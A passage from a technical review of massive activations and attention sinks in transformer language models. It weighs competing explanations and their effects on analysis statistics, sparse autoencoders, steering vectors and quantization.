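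The peak triples without weight decay, plausibly because weight decay penalizes the large weights that a step-up block needs. The larger peak does not come with more sinks or better predictions. Doubling the training tokens halves the peak and increases the number of sinks. Once a vector is long enough to dominate the normalized input, further length changes that input little, so the peak can vary widely without much effect on attention.

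In models that received no training signal for predictions at early positions, the sink ratio collapsed, while the peak rose as high as 42,365 in one further run. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly serve short-range prediction. However, they measured every sink ratio on 64-token texts, and these models were never trained to predict at any of those positions. The same heads could still have sinks at position 3,000. They also don't report the position of the token that produced each peak, so the largest peak may not belong to the first token.

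### A separate channel for the output

The residual stream has two uses that could conflict: it holds intermediate results that later layers may overwrite, and it holds the final state from which the model predicts the next token. If massive activations were a makeshift solution to that conflict, a model with a separate channel for its final state should not need them there. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* tested this in models of 160 and 290 million parameters. Each had a scratch stream $D$, which blocks could write to and erase from, and a protected stream $C$, which could only accumulate:

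$$C_\ell=C_{\ell-1}+c_\ell\,P(D_\ell).$$

The gate $c_\ell$ controls how much layer $\ell$ adds from the scratch stream, and $P$ is a learned map that starts as the identity. By the end of training, the models predicted from $C$ alone.

The outlier reappeared in the protected stream. The table gives results at 290 million parameters for the channel with the largest average magnitude. Persistence is the share of layers in which the same channel is largest.

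| Stream | Size relative to the median channel | Value at first token relative to average token | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 28.3 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 | 0.50 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 | 0.58 |
| Protected stream, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 | 0.96 |

The paper interprets the reappearance as evidence that massive activations have a function, because the model rebuilt them in the stream that produces its output. But the protected stream is a running sum of copies of the scratch stream, and the outlier occupies channel 22 in both. The scratch stream still feeds attention through a normalized input, so anything that favours a large vector in an ordinary model can also act there, and the result may simply be copied into the protected stream. The effect of the sparsity penalty also has a mechanical explanation. The penalty discourages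 layers from adding to the protected stream, and a stream that changes less between layers will more often keep the same largest channel.

The outliers also differ from those of large models. If only the first token of a 100-token text had a massive activation, its value would be almost 100 times the average. In the ordinary model the ratio is 1.01, so the outlier channel is about as large at the first token as elsewhere, and the baseline hardly shows a massive first-token activation. The paper acknowledges that its models are small and that it trained only one per setting. Its evidence that a high-norm first token persists after redesign is therefore weak.

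### Letting attention heads do nothing

The most widely cited explanation is the one Cancedda gives for sinks. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add must still attend to some token, and attending to the sink has little effect on its output. The gating experiments are good evidence for this, since adding a gate that can turn off a head's output removes both the sink and the large vector.

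Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation in *From Attention to Activation* by changing the softmax. Their softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator (GPT-OSS adds a learned term instead), so a head whose scores are all very negative contributes almost nothing. They trained GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters with softmax-1, with a modified optimizer called OrthoAdam, and with both. The peaks below are the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers, and the attention column gives how often a query attends most to the first token.

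| Softmax | Optimizer | Perplexity | First token attended to most | Peak at first token | Peak at other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 22.9 | 52.7% | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 22.7 | 2.4% | 1,134 | 968 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 42.4% | 4,285 | 433 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 1.9% | 318 | 262 |

Kaul and colleagues conclude that first-token attention and outlier activations are unrelated problems that need separate solutions. This holds for the outliers at ordinary tokens, which softmax-1 hardly changes, but at the first token softmax-1 reduces the peak activation from seven times that of other tokens to about the same level. So in these models the first token has unusually large activations only when the softmax leads heads to use it as a sink.

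*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) uses the same idea to explain how sinks, small value vectors and large hidden states develop during training. It studies models of one to three layers on an artificial task, Bigram-Backcopy, in which the next token usually depends only on the current token but sometimes repeats an earlier one. A head that does the copying is active on some inputs and dormant on others, and when dormant it attends to the first token. According to the paper's analysis, the three features reinforce one another. For example, a head that relies on a sink does best if the sink's value vector is small, and a smaller value vector makes attending to the sink less disruptive. The paper also reports similar heads in the pretrained models Llama and OLMo.

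In the 7B experiments, sandwich normalization broke this loop by cutting the peak sevenfold while leaving the sinks in place. Heads can therefore have no effect even when there is no very large vector to attend to. The explanation accounts for the sink better than for the vector's length.

A sink's attention pattern alone does not prove that the head is doing nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in vision transformers. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual size and contributed almost nothing, while others had value vectors of normal size and sent the same information to many patches. Gating eliminated the first kind but increased the number of the second. Vision transformers attend in both directions, so language models may differ.

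### An effect of the optimizer

Unlike plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, scales each weight's update according to the recent size of that weight's gradient. Because Adam works weight by weight, it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, which could explain why extreme values settle in a few fixed channels. OrthoAdam removes this preference by applying a fixed random rotation to the gradients before Adam's calculation and reversing it afterwards.

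Kaul and colleagues measured outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed activations and rises when a few channels dominate. In a model with softmax-1, replacing Adam with OrthoAdam lowered kurtosis from 140 to 3.0. Training eight times longer using SGD with momentum gave a kurtosis of 5.0 and a better perplexity than Adam (25.3 against 26.6).

These comparisons all used softmax-1, which had already removed the sink. With the ordinary softmax, a model trained with OrthoAdam still had a kurtosis of 323. The first-token peak in the table above fell by only about 40 percent, and in a small Llama-style model it did not fall (4,686 with OrthoAdam, 4,623 with Adam). No SGD run used the ordinary softmax, so the experiments do not show how SGD would affect the first token of a standard model.

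Kurtosis is also the wrong measure for a shared direction. A vector of length 932 spread evenly over 4,096 channels would have no activation above 15 and no outliers, but it could still be twenty times longer than its neighbours and the same in every text. The optimizer plausibly influences which channels the direction occupies and how many, but it does not explain why first tokens have a common direction.

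### A learned bias

A sink head adds nearly the same vector to every token, so it may serve as a bias, a learned term that doesn't depend on the input. This explains the shared direction more naturally than the other proposed reasons do, because a bias has to be the same in every text.

In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens, and it attracts attention because their queries point in nearly the same direction as its key. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* concludes from this that the sink acts as a key bias, which stores surplus attention and adds little to the output. The same study trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, and found no sinks. It also found that sinks appear only after effective training on enough data, and that weight decay encourages them.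 Sun and colleagues likewise saw a lower sink ratio without weight decay.

The best evidence about the vector itself comes from a 2024 experiment in which Sun, Chen and colleagues gave the attention heads of small GPT-2 models an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. Massive activations disappeared once the model had these explicit biases, and *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* cites the result as support for the view that massive activations can be removed.

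That experiment shows that a bias can replace the large vector, but it doesn't show that every bias needs a large vector. The models with DynamicTanh and sandwich normalization have many attention sinks without one. A large vector may just be the easiest way for a pre-norm model to make a token's normalized state constant.

### Regulation of gradients

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in backpropagation, the backward pass that works out how each hidden state contributed to the loss. If $a_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, then the gradient at the value vector of token $s$ is

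$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t .$$

During backpropagation, a token's value vector receives a sum of gradients from the tokens that attend to it, weighted by their attention. If every token in a text of 2,048 tokens gives the first token half its attention, the weights in this sum add up to about 1,024, compared with 1 for the average token. In several models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues found that gradients at the first token's normalized input were typically 10 to 100 times as large as the average for the next 31 tokens.

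RMSNorm weakens a gradient in proportion to the length of the hidden state. Ignoring the scale factors, it multiplies gradients by at most $\sqrt d/\lVert h\rVert$, which is about 18 for a vector of length 3.49 and 0.07 for one of length 932. A long vector at the first token therefore reduces the concentrated gradient that reaches earlier layers. In the models that Chen and colleagues trained, the tokens with the most amplified gradients also had the longest vectors, and the gradient in the residual stream hardly changed from layer to layer.

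To test whether the gradients cause the large norm, they weakened them by another route. Their method, V-scale, replaces each value vector $v$ by

$$\hat v=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v,$$

which shrinks small value vectors, such as those of sinks, along with the gradients that pass through them. In a 300-million-parameter model, the median gradient ratio fell from 40.3 to 5.6, and the first token's norm fell clearly while the sinks remained. In a control, the forward pass used the original $v$ and only the gradients changed. The norm fell in this case too.

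The control is strong evidence that gradients on the value path influence how long the vector becomes. Whether it becomes long in order to regulate them is another matter, since nothing in the loss rewards small gradients. Geometry suggests a mechanism that needs no such reward. Lengthening $h$ doesn't change RMSNorm's output, so the gradient $g$ that passes back through it is perpendicular to $h$. A step of size $\eta$ along that gradient gives

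$$\lVert h-\eta g\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2+\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

Strong gradients would then lengthen the vector, which would weaken the gradients and slow further growth. This argument is only a sketch, because training updates weights rather than hidden states, and the skip connection carries gradients that are not perpendicular to $h$.

Changing the gradients also changes what the value matrices learn, so the control does not rule out a less direct cause of the smaller norm. Chen and colleagues tested only dense models similar to Llama and do not rule out effects of the data, the optimizer or numerical precision. In the long-context runs of Sun and colleagues, the peak rose tenfold while sinks, its supposed cause, nearly vanished on short test texts. These runs would contradict the account if sinks were really that rare in those models. Regulation requires only that the vector be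 long, so it does not explain why different first tokens would point the same way.

### Causal attention as a cause

In 2025, Wang and colleagues conjectured that causal attention is one of the defining factors behind high-norm tokens. Their comparisons with Mistral and BERT support this only weakly, for the reasons given earlier, and DINOv2 has high-norm tokens even though it doesn't use a causal mask.

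Sun and colleagues kept the causal mask in every 7B model they trained, so these runs do not test whether the mask is necessary for very large activations. The mask is not sufficient, because the peak activation ranged from 92 to more than 42,000 across these models. Whether a causal model develops a very large activation depends on its normalization and gating.

Kaul and colleagues came closest to a direct test in a language model. They trained a GPT-2 model in which the first ten tokens could all attend to one another. One token still dominated attention, but it was the fifth, not the first. Under an ordinary causal mask, only the first token is visible to every other token, but in this model all ten were. The mask therefore seems to affect which token becomes the sink more than whether one forms. GPT-2's learned position vectors may have made it easier for one of the ten to become the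 sink, so a model with rotary encoding might behave differently. Kaul and colleagues also measured attention but not norm. Training the 7B baseline with bidirectional attention and measuring its hidden states would test the conjecture properly.

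## Effects on statistics computed from hidden states

Researchers often collect the hidden states of a text in one matrix and summarize them by averages, principal components or similar statistics. A single high-norm token can determine the result, because many of these statistics add up squared lengths. One direction dominates the residual stream in this sense, but ordinary tokens may have hardly any component along it.

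### One long row in a matrix

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows $h_1,\dots,h_n$ are the hidden states of a text's $n$ tokens at one layer. Its largest singular value $\sigma_1$ is at least the length of $Xv$ for any vector $v$ of length 1. If $h_1$ is the longest row and $v=h_1/\lVert h_1\rVert$, then

$$\sigma_1^2\;\ge\;\lVert Xv\rVert^2=\lVert h_1\rVert^2+\sum_{i\ge2}\lVert h_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i\;\ge\;\lVert h_1\rVert^2,$$

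where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $h_i$ and $h_1$. The squares of all singular values add up to the total squared length of the rows, so the long token's share of that total is also a lower bound on the share that lies along a single direction.

Wang and colleagues measured average norms of 932.25 for initial tokens and 46.88 for ordinary ones after the step-up layer of LLaMA2-7B. At these averages, an initial token has about 395 times the squared norm of an ordinary token. It would account for 86 percent of the total squared norm in a text of 64 tokens, 44 percent in a text of 512, and 9 percent in a text of 4,096. An initial token can therefore dominate a statistic computed from short texts but hardly affect one computed from long texts.

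A single long token would have this effect whatever its direction, but the shared direction matters when a text has several long tokens. In a text of 512 tokens, two of which have norm 932.25, 61 percent of the total squared length is in one direction if those two are parallel, whereas two directions would have 30 percent each if they were at right angles.

### Matrix-based entropy

The same inequality explains a puzzle about the middle layers. Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly the squared length is spread over directions:

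$$H(X)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}.$$

The matrix-based entropy of a layer's hidden states is zero if all token vectors lie on one line, and highest if all directions hold equal shares of the total squared norm. In many models it falls steeply in the middle layers and recovers near the end, a pattern called a compression valley. Earlier work explained the valley as an information bottleneck, in which the model discards information that is no longer needed.

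Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace it to massive activations instead. Let $c$ be the squared norm of the long token divided by the summed squared norms of all others, and let $\alpha$ be the average of $\cos^2\theta_i$ over the others, weighted by their squared norms. The inequality above then becomes

$$p_1\ge p=\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$

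For a given $p$, entropy is highest when the remaining $1-p$ is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, where $r$ is the number of nonzero singular values. This gives

$$H(X)\le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1).$$

With the LLaMA2-7B norms and $\alpha=0$, the limits are:

| Tokens in the text | Share of the high-norm token | Upper limit on entropy | Maximum without the high-norm token's dominance |
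|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 86% | 1.4 bits | 6 bits |
| 512 | 44% | 6.1 bits | 9 bits |
| 4,096 | 9% | 11.4 bits | 12 bits |

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the start symbol's norm with the entropy at each layer on 7,500 school mathematics problems in six models (two Pythia models, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B). Entropy fell where the start symbol's norm jumped, and the layer-to-layer changes in the two had an average correlation of −0.9. Three larger models, up to the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, showed the same pattern on a single problem. In Gemma 7B, the start symbol instead has a high norm from the embedding onwards, and the imbalance arises because the other tokens' norms shrink.

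In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the limit was almost equal to the measured entropy, and the term with $\alpha$ contributed little. So the norm of one token's hidden state accounts for nearly the whole valley in entropy in that model, even if the other tokens don't become more alike.

To test causality, the researchers deleted what selected feed-forward blocks add to the start symbol, without changing other tokens' updates. In LLaMA3-8B, deleting the first layer's contribution alone kept the start symbol's norm within twice that of other tokens and kept entropy at 0.4 to 0.5, where it would otherwise fall to 0.02. The share of heads with a sink on the start symbol dropped from 85–100 percent to zero. In Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M, the norm rises in several stages, and deleting one stage removed only part of the compression.

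### What remains without the token

The paper gives those entropy values in bits but also calls the plotted quantity normalized entropy, which would run from 0 to 1. An entropy of 0.5 bits would mean that one direction still holds at least $2^{-0.5}$, or 71 percent, of the squared length after the massive activation is gone. A normalized value of 0.5 would mean half the maximum entropy, which is far less compressed. Under either reading, the entropy stays well below its maximum, so some unevenness among the tokens remains.

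One can also leave the model unchanged and drop the first token from the statistic. Delisle and Tan (2026) did this for principal components in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the first principal component held 97 percent of the variance with the first token included and 3 percent without it. The hidden states of this model's ordinary tokens are evidently not concentrated in one direction, which makes the normalized reading of the entropy values more plausible. But the two statistics differ, because principal component analysis first subtracts the average hidden state, which removes any component that all tokens share.

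Subtracting the average does not remove the high-norm token's influence. If one of $n$ tokens has a component of length $L$ along a direction and the others have none, the subtraction reduces the sum of squares along that direction only from $L^2$ to $L^2(1-1/n)$. For 64 tokens, the reduction is less than 2 percent.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component still held 99.7 percent of the variance with the first position left out. A few high-norm tokens at later positions would be enough to explain this. If their hidden states have 1,000 times the norm of ordinary ones, one such token in about 3,000 would produce that share.

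These results weaken a broader theory that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues base on the entropy valley. They propose that models mix information between tokens in the early layers, compress it in the middle and refine it at the end. They support this with the finding that simple classifiers trained on hidden states work best at 25 to 75 percent of the network's depth. But if one token causes the fall in entropy, the fall is not evidence that the other tokens carry less information or have a simpler structure. The classifiers' best depth and the valley may coincide for unrelated reasons.

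### Cosine similarity between ordinary tokens

An earlier, similar-sounding finding by Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) concerns a different statistic, anisotropy, which they defined as the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs of tokens. A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributes. They used 500,000 pairs from 128-token Wikipedia texts. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.981, and one of the 768 coordinates contributed 99.6 percent of it. In the final layer of GPT-2, the average was 0.885, and the largest contribution from a single coordinate was 76 percent.

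High-norm first tokens cannot cause such averages. Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so a first token counts no more than any other, and fewer than 2 percent of random pairs from 128-token texts include one. The rogue dimensions that cause these averages must therefore be large at ordinary tokens. BERT has rogue dimensions even though Wang and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in it.

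Rogue dimensions can also determine which pairs count as similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5 percent of the variance in the old ones. The coordinates that dominated the cosines were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions. To correct for this, they standardized each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity.

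High-norm tokens can distort standardization unless they are excluded first. A value of 802 at one token in 64 gives its channel a standard deviation of about 100, even if the other 63 values are near zero. Dividing by 100 then almost erases the ordinary tokens' values in that channel.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) extends this line of work to vectors that represent whole sentences. It compares 19 similarity measures on seven datasets, using 19 encoders, some of which are language models with up to seven billion parameters. Parupudi calls an encoder crowded if a single coordinate holds more than 1 percent of the variance. The best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with human labels by 0.055 on average for the nine crowded encoders, but by 0.001 for the other ten. Most of the winning measures compare the order of the coordinates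 or their absolute differences, so one huge coordinate cannot determine the result.

Parupudi then removed the ten leading principal directions from each encoder's vectors. On the crowded encoders, cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87 percent. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10 percent. On the well-spread encoders, removing the leading directions made cosine slightly worse because those directions carry useful content. Most models fine-tuned to produce sentence vectors were well spread, so the problem mainly affects sentence vectors taken straight from a general language model.

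GPT-2 was the extreme case. One coordinate held 41 percent of the variance, and the average cosine between random sentences was 0.996. Its sentence vectors are averages over tokens, so a high-norm first token could contribute, unlike in the comparison of single tokens. Parupudi's measure of crowding does not separate that contribution from the effect of coordinates that are large at every token.

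### The drift towards the first token

Ordinary tokens may drift towards the high-norm direction, since their cosine similarity to the first token tends to rise after the step-up layer. Shin and colleagues found this drift and used it to choose which tokens to update. In selected layers, their method updates only the third of the tokens closest to a right angle with the first token, and the rest skip most of the layer. In Llama-2-13B, with computation reduced by 20 percent, this gave a perplexity of 8.74, compared with 10.83 for random selection and 11.85 for the opposite selection. A token's angle to the first token is therefore a useful guide to how much it still needs updating, but these results don't explain what causes the drift.

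Attention is the most obvious candidate, because sink heads add a multiple of the first token's value vector to every later token. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes such a process in Phi-3-medium. Two tokens acted as sinks in one head of layer 3, and the head's outputs for later tokens formed two clusters depending on which sink each token attended to. The clusters were still visible at the feed-forward block of layer 17. A sink can thus add a lasting shared component to the tokens that attend to it. However, Zhang, Khan and Papyan offer this account for sinks later in the text, and suspect that the first token works more like a fixed bias.

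The first token's value vectors are also small. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that their median length is 0.05 to 0.30 times that of a typical value vector in the same head. Suppose a head gives the first token 80 percent of its attention and the ratio is 0.1. The first token then contributes 0.08 times the length of a typical value vector to the output, while the remaining tokens together can contribute up to 0.2 times that length. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that only sinks with large value vectors strongly influence other hidden states. Small contributions could add up over dozens of layers, but only if they point in the same direction.

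The greater difficulty for this explanation is the direction of the vectors that attention adds to the other tokens. Each head's value and output matrices transform the first token's state, and the result need not lie along the high-norm direction. If it is perpendicular to that direction, adding it makes the other tokens more similar to each other without bringing them closer to the first token. Similarly, Fesser and colleagues point out that in vision transformers, adding exactly the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, so the tokens need not collapse onto one another.

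Part of the drift could also come from RMSNorm's learned scale factors $w$, since Shin and colleagues compared normalized vectors. If almost all of the first token's length lies in one massive channel $m$, the cosine with an ordinary token $h$ is approximately, apart from its sign,

$$\frac{w_m h_m}{\lVert w\odot h\rVert}.$$

This can rise from layer to layer because $w_m$ grows relative to the other factors, even if $h$ does not change direction. But this effect can't fully explain why the method works. When Shin and colleagues selected tokens by their raw hidden states, perplexity was 9.64, worse than 8.74 but still better than random selection. Measuring the drift in the residual stream, with and without the first token's contribution to attention, would separate the two explanations.

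Shin and colleagues saw no consistent trend in the similarity between ordinary tokens, which is compatible with a small common drift. If two tokens each have a cosine of 0.2 with the first token and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is $0.2^2=0.04$. The drift also adds little to the dominance of one direction. With $\alpha=0.04$, that direction's guaranteed share in the 64-token example rises from 86.3 to 86.8 percent.

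### Averages, probes and steering vectors

Averaging over tokens is a common way to represent a text by one vector. In the 64-token example, the first token contributes a vector of length $932.25/64=14.6$ to the average. If the 63 ordinary tokens are perpendicular to it and to each other, together they contribute only $46.88\sqrt{63}/64=5.8$. The averages of two unrelated texts then have a cosine of

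$$\frac{14.6^2}{14.6^2+5.8^2}\approx0.86,$$

the same as the high-norm token's share of the squared length. Two 512-token texts would have a cosine of 0.44. Texts would thus appear more similar merely because they are short.

Averaging can also distort the results of a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states to test what information they contain. The first token's contribution to an average is inversely proportional to the number of tokens, so it falls from 14.6 at 64 tokens to 1.8 at 512. If the classes differ in text length, a probe trained on averages could use this contribution to distinguish them by length. Training the probe on individual ordinary tokens avoids the problem. Training it on the first token alone is pointless in a causal model, because that token's hidden state contains no information about the text that follows.

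The same error can affect steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. They often compute a steering vector as the difference between the average hidden states of two sets of texts. If all texts have the same length, the first tokens' contributions nearly cancel. If one set has 20 tokens per text and the other 40, the difference contains a component of length $932.25\,(1/20-1/40)=23.3$ along the high-norm direction. Using more texts doesn't reduce this component, because every text in a set contributes the same amount. Adding the component alone to an ordinary token's hidden state of length 47, at right angles to it, would rotate that hidden state by about 26 degrees. Averaging only ordinary tokens, or comparing a single token from each text, such as the last, prevents the error.

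### Principal components and sparse autoencoders

Some researchers leave out the first token. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) excludes initial tokens from its principal-component plots of what attention and feed-forward blocks add in GPT-2 and LLaMA. For hidden states, the first token must be excluded before the components are computed, because otherwise it determines the first axis. The same study also shows a version in which every vector is scaled to length 1, which keeps all the tokens but prevents the first token's large norm from dominating.

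Sparse autoencoders need similar care. They learn a large set of directions, called features, and reconstruct each hidden state as a sum of a few of them, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a meaningful concept. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, excludes start symbols, end symbols and padding. It also divides all hidden states by one constant so that their average squared norm is 1. For a model like LLaMA2-7B, including start symbols in that average would give ordinary tokens in 64-token texts a norm of 0.37 instead of 1.

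Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the middle layers of ten models. With high-norm tokens included, the first principal component in these layers accounted for between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance. The two lowest shares, 70 and 78 percent, were in Gemma 2 models, so there is a dominant direction even in a family where Oh and colleagues found no attention sinks.

The usual score for an autoencoder is the fraction of variance that its reconstruction fails to explain. If $w_1$ is the first component's share of the variance, this fraction splits into

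$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{first}}+(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

Autoencoders reproduce the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The total error therefore understates the error in the other components by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the first component unexplained, so the total understated that error by a factor of about 890.

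The dominant direction also made it harder to identify important features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set each one to zero. In the five most affected models, on average 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, whereas 19 to 27 would be expected among 50 randomly chosen features.

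An autoencoder can build one long vector from many combinations of features, for example one feature parallel to the vector, or several at an angle to it whose perpendicular components cancel. The training objective limits how many features are active but not how strongly, so it doesn't favour either solution, and different training runs learn different combinations. Zeroing one of the angled features then does great damage because the perpendicular components of the others no longer cancel. In four models, removing only the perpendicular component of a top feature reproduced at least 88 percent of the damage. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on activation strength in GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent.

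The main proposed remedy is to subtract the first principal component from each hidden state, train the autoencoder on the rest, and add the component back to its output. In the affected models, between 73 and 99.5 percent of the top 50 features then recurred, compared with 4 to 39.5 percent before. When the new autoencoders' outputs replaced the original hidden states, the models' predictions worsened by up to 44 percent less than with the old ones.

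Subtracting the first component has two advantages over leaving out the first token. It works for models such as Qwen-2.5-7B, whose high-norm tokens are not confined to the first position, and it preserves the large vector when researchers put the reconstruction back into the model. An autoencoder trained without high-norm tokens is unlikely to reproduce one, so researchers who use such an autoencoder need to leave those tokens' hidden states in place. The disadvantage of subtraction is that it also removes whatever ordinary tokens contain along the first component, so the autoencoder cannot find features there.

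## Applied tests: quantization and tracing a model's ancestry

Wang and colleagues tested the explanation of high-norm tokens on two practical problems. If the step-up and step-down blocks produce the extreme values, compressing a model should do most of its damage in those blocks. The high-norm direction should also help identify which models share an ancestor, if it forms early in training and then does not change.

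### How one outlier ruins the precision of other numbers

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits, which saves memory and speeds up computation. A common scheme replaces each entry $x$ of an array $X$ by the integer nearest to $x/\Delta$, with the step size

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|X|}{2^{N-1}-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. Multiplying the integer by $\Delta$ gives back an approximation of $x$. With 8 bits the denominator is 127. If the largest entry is 2.54, the step is 0.02, and 0.347 comes back as 0.34. If the same array also contains the value 1,270, the step is 10, and every entry between −5 and 5 becomes zero.

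This problem arises at the input to $W_{\text{down}}$, which is not normalized. The step-up block's extreme values first appear there, and the step-down block needs similarly extreme values to write a vector that cancels the one the step-up block wrote. If all tokens share one step size, the first token's values make it so large that most values for ordinary tokens round to zero, and the block adds almost nothing to those tokens. A long hidden state does not cause this problem by itself, because RMSNorm rescales it before the query, key, value, gate and up matrices receive it.

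Yang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, measured the inputs to the linear layers of many models. In models with gated feed-forward blocks, the largest values occurred in the inputs to $W_{\text{down}}$ in early and late layers, and only at a few tokens. Models without gates also had hidden states with very large norms, but the inputs to their linear layers stayed modest. Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025), in *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, found values above 1,000 in the inputs to $W_{\text{down}}$ in the second and second-to-last layers of LLaMA2-7B. These are the model's step-up and step-down layers.

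### Protecting two layers

Wang and colleagues quantized weights and activations to 8 bits with one step size per array, then repeated the test with the activations entering $W_{\text{down}}$ in the step-up and step-down layers kept at higher precision. They used plain rounding and SmoothQuant, which divides each activation channel by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant. The table gives perplexity on WikiText2.

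| Model | Method | Unquantized | All layers quantized | Two layers protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Plain rounding | 5.38 | 9.84 | 6.75 |
| LLaMA2-7B | SmoothQuant | 5.38 | 12.97 | 6.64 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Plain rounding | 6.22 | 63.31 | 10.86 |
| LLaMA3-8B | SmoothQuant | 6.22 | 58.02 | 11.18 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction error, so the fall from 63.31 to 10.86 overstates the improvement. Protecting the two layers removed between 62 and 76 percent of the increase in prediction error in each of the four rows.

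The experiment has no control in which two other layers get the same protection. Yang and colleagues had already run a good substitute for this control. They ranked linear layers by how far the most extreme token in the input exceeded the median token, then quantized the inputs of four layers at a time. In LLaMA2-13B, quantizing the four most extreme inputs raised perplexity from 6.84 to 15.09, while quantizing four from the middle or bottom of the ranking left it at 6.84. In Mistral-7B, the four most extreme raised it from 8.35 to 69.45, and the others had practically no effect.

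They also published much the same remedy a year before Wang and colleagues. Leaving the inputs of 6 of LLaMA2-13B's 160 linear layers unquantized lowered perplexity on WikiText2 from 34.09 to 5.24, compared with 4.79 for the original model. Wang and colleagues add a reason for choosing particular layers.

Some of the remaining damage in LLaMA2-7B may come from layer 32, which Wang and colleagues left quantized. Czakó and colleagues found a large quantization error at $W_{\text{down}}$ in that layer too, with large values at several tokens.

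Together these results are strong evidence for where the extreme values arise, but they don't test whether high-norm tokens share a direction. The remedy depends only on the size of the values entering $W_{\text{down}}$, so it would work equally well if every high-norm token pointed a different way.

### Other ways to handle the outliers

Giving each token its own step size limits the loss of precision to the high-norm token. Yang and colleagues found that this method loses almost no accuracy at 8 bits, but that using a single step size and leaving a few layers unquantized is faster and nearly as accurate. Wang and colleagues note that few graphics processors support the finer scheme that Meta used for Llama 3.

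Another method works because only the first full stop or line break in a text becomes high-norm. Yang and colleagues ran a three-token prefix through the unquantized model, stored its keys and values, and placed them before every text. For LLaMA2-7B, the prefix was the start symbol, the word "all" and a full stop. Later full stops no longer produced extreme values, and perplexity fell from 8.63 to 5.76, the same as with selected layers left unquantized. The prefix changes no layer's precision, so this is useful evidence about which tokens raise perplexity under quantization. In LLaMA2-70B the prefix helped less (perplexity fell from 8.06 to 6.01, against 3.83 with unquantized layers), so three tokens probably don't account for all the extreme values in the larger model.

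At 4 bits, high-norm tokens still have a large quantization error even when each token has its own step size. A popular fix is to rotate the vector before quantizing it, which spreads an outlier over all coordinates, and to apply the reverse rotation to the weights. Rotation lowered the error in most of LLaMA2-7B, but Czakó and colleagues found that it raised the error at $W_{\text{down}}$ in layers 2 and 31.

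For example, a vector of 11,008 entries, the size of this input, might have one value of 1,000 and the rest around 0.1 in magnitude. At 4 bits the step is 143, so rounding preserves the outlier exactly and sets the other entries to zero, with a mean squared error of about 0.01. After rotation, every entry is close to 9.5 or −9.5 and the largest is about 9.9, so the step is 1.4. Most entries then round to 9.9 or −9.9, which raises the mean squared error to about 0.16.

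Czakó and colleagues therefore scale the channels before rotating. The scaling, as in SmoothQuant, moves part of the outlier into the weights. This combination gave the lowest error in most cases, but they tested it on one text of 128 tokens and did not measure perplexity.

### The high-norm direction as a signature

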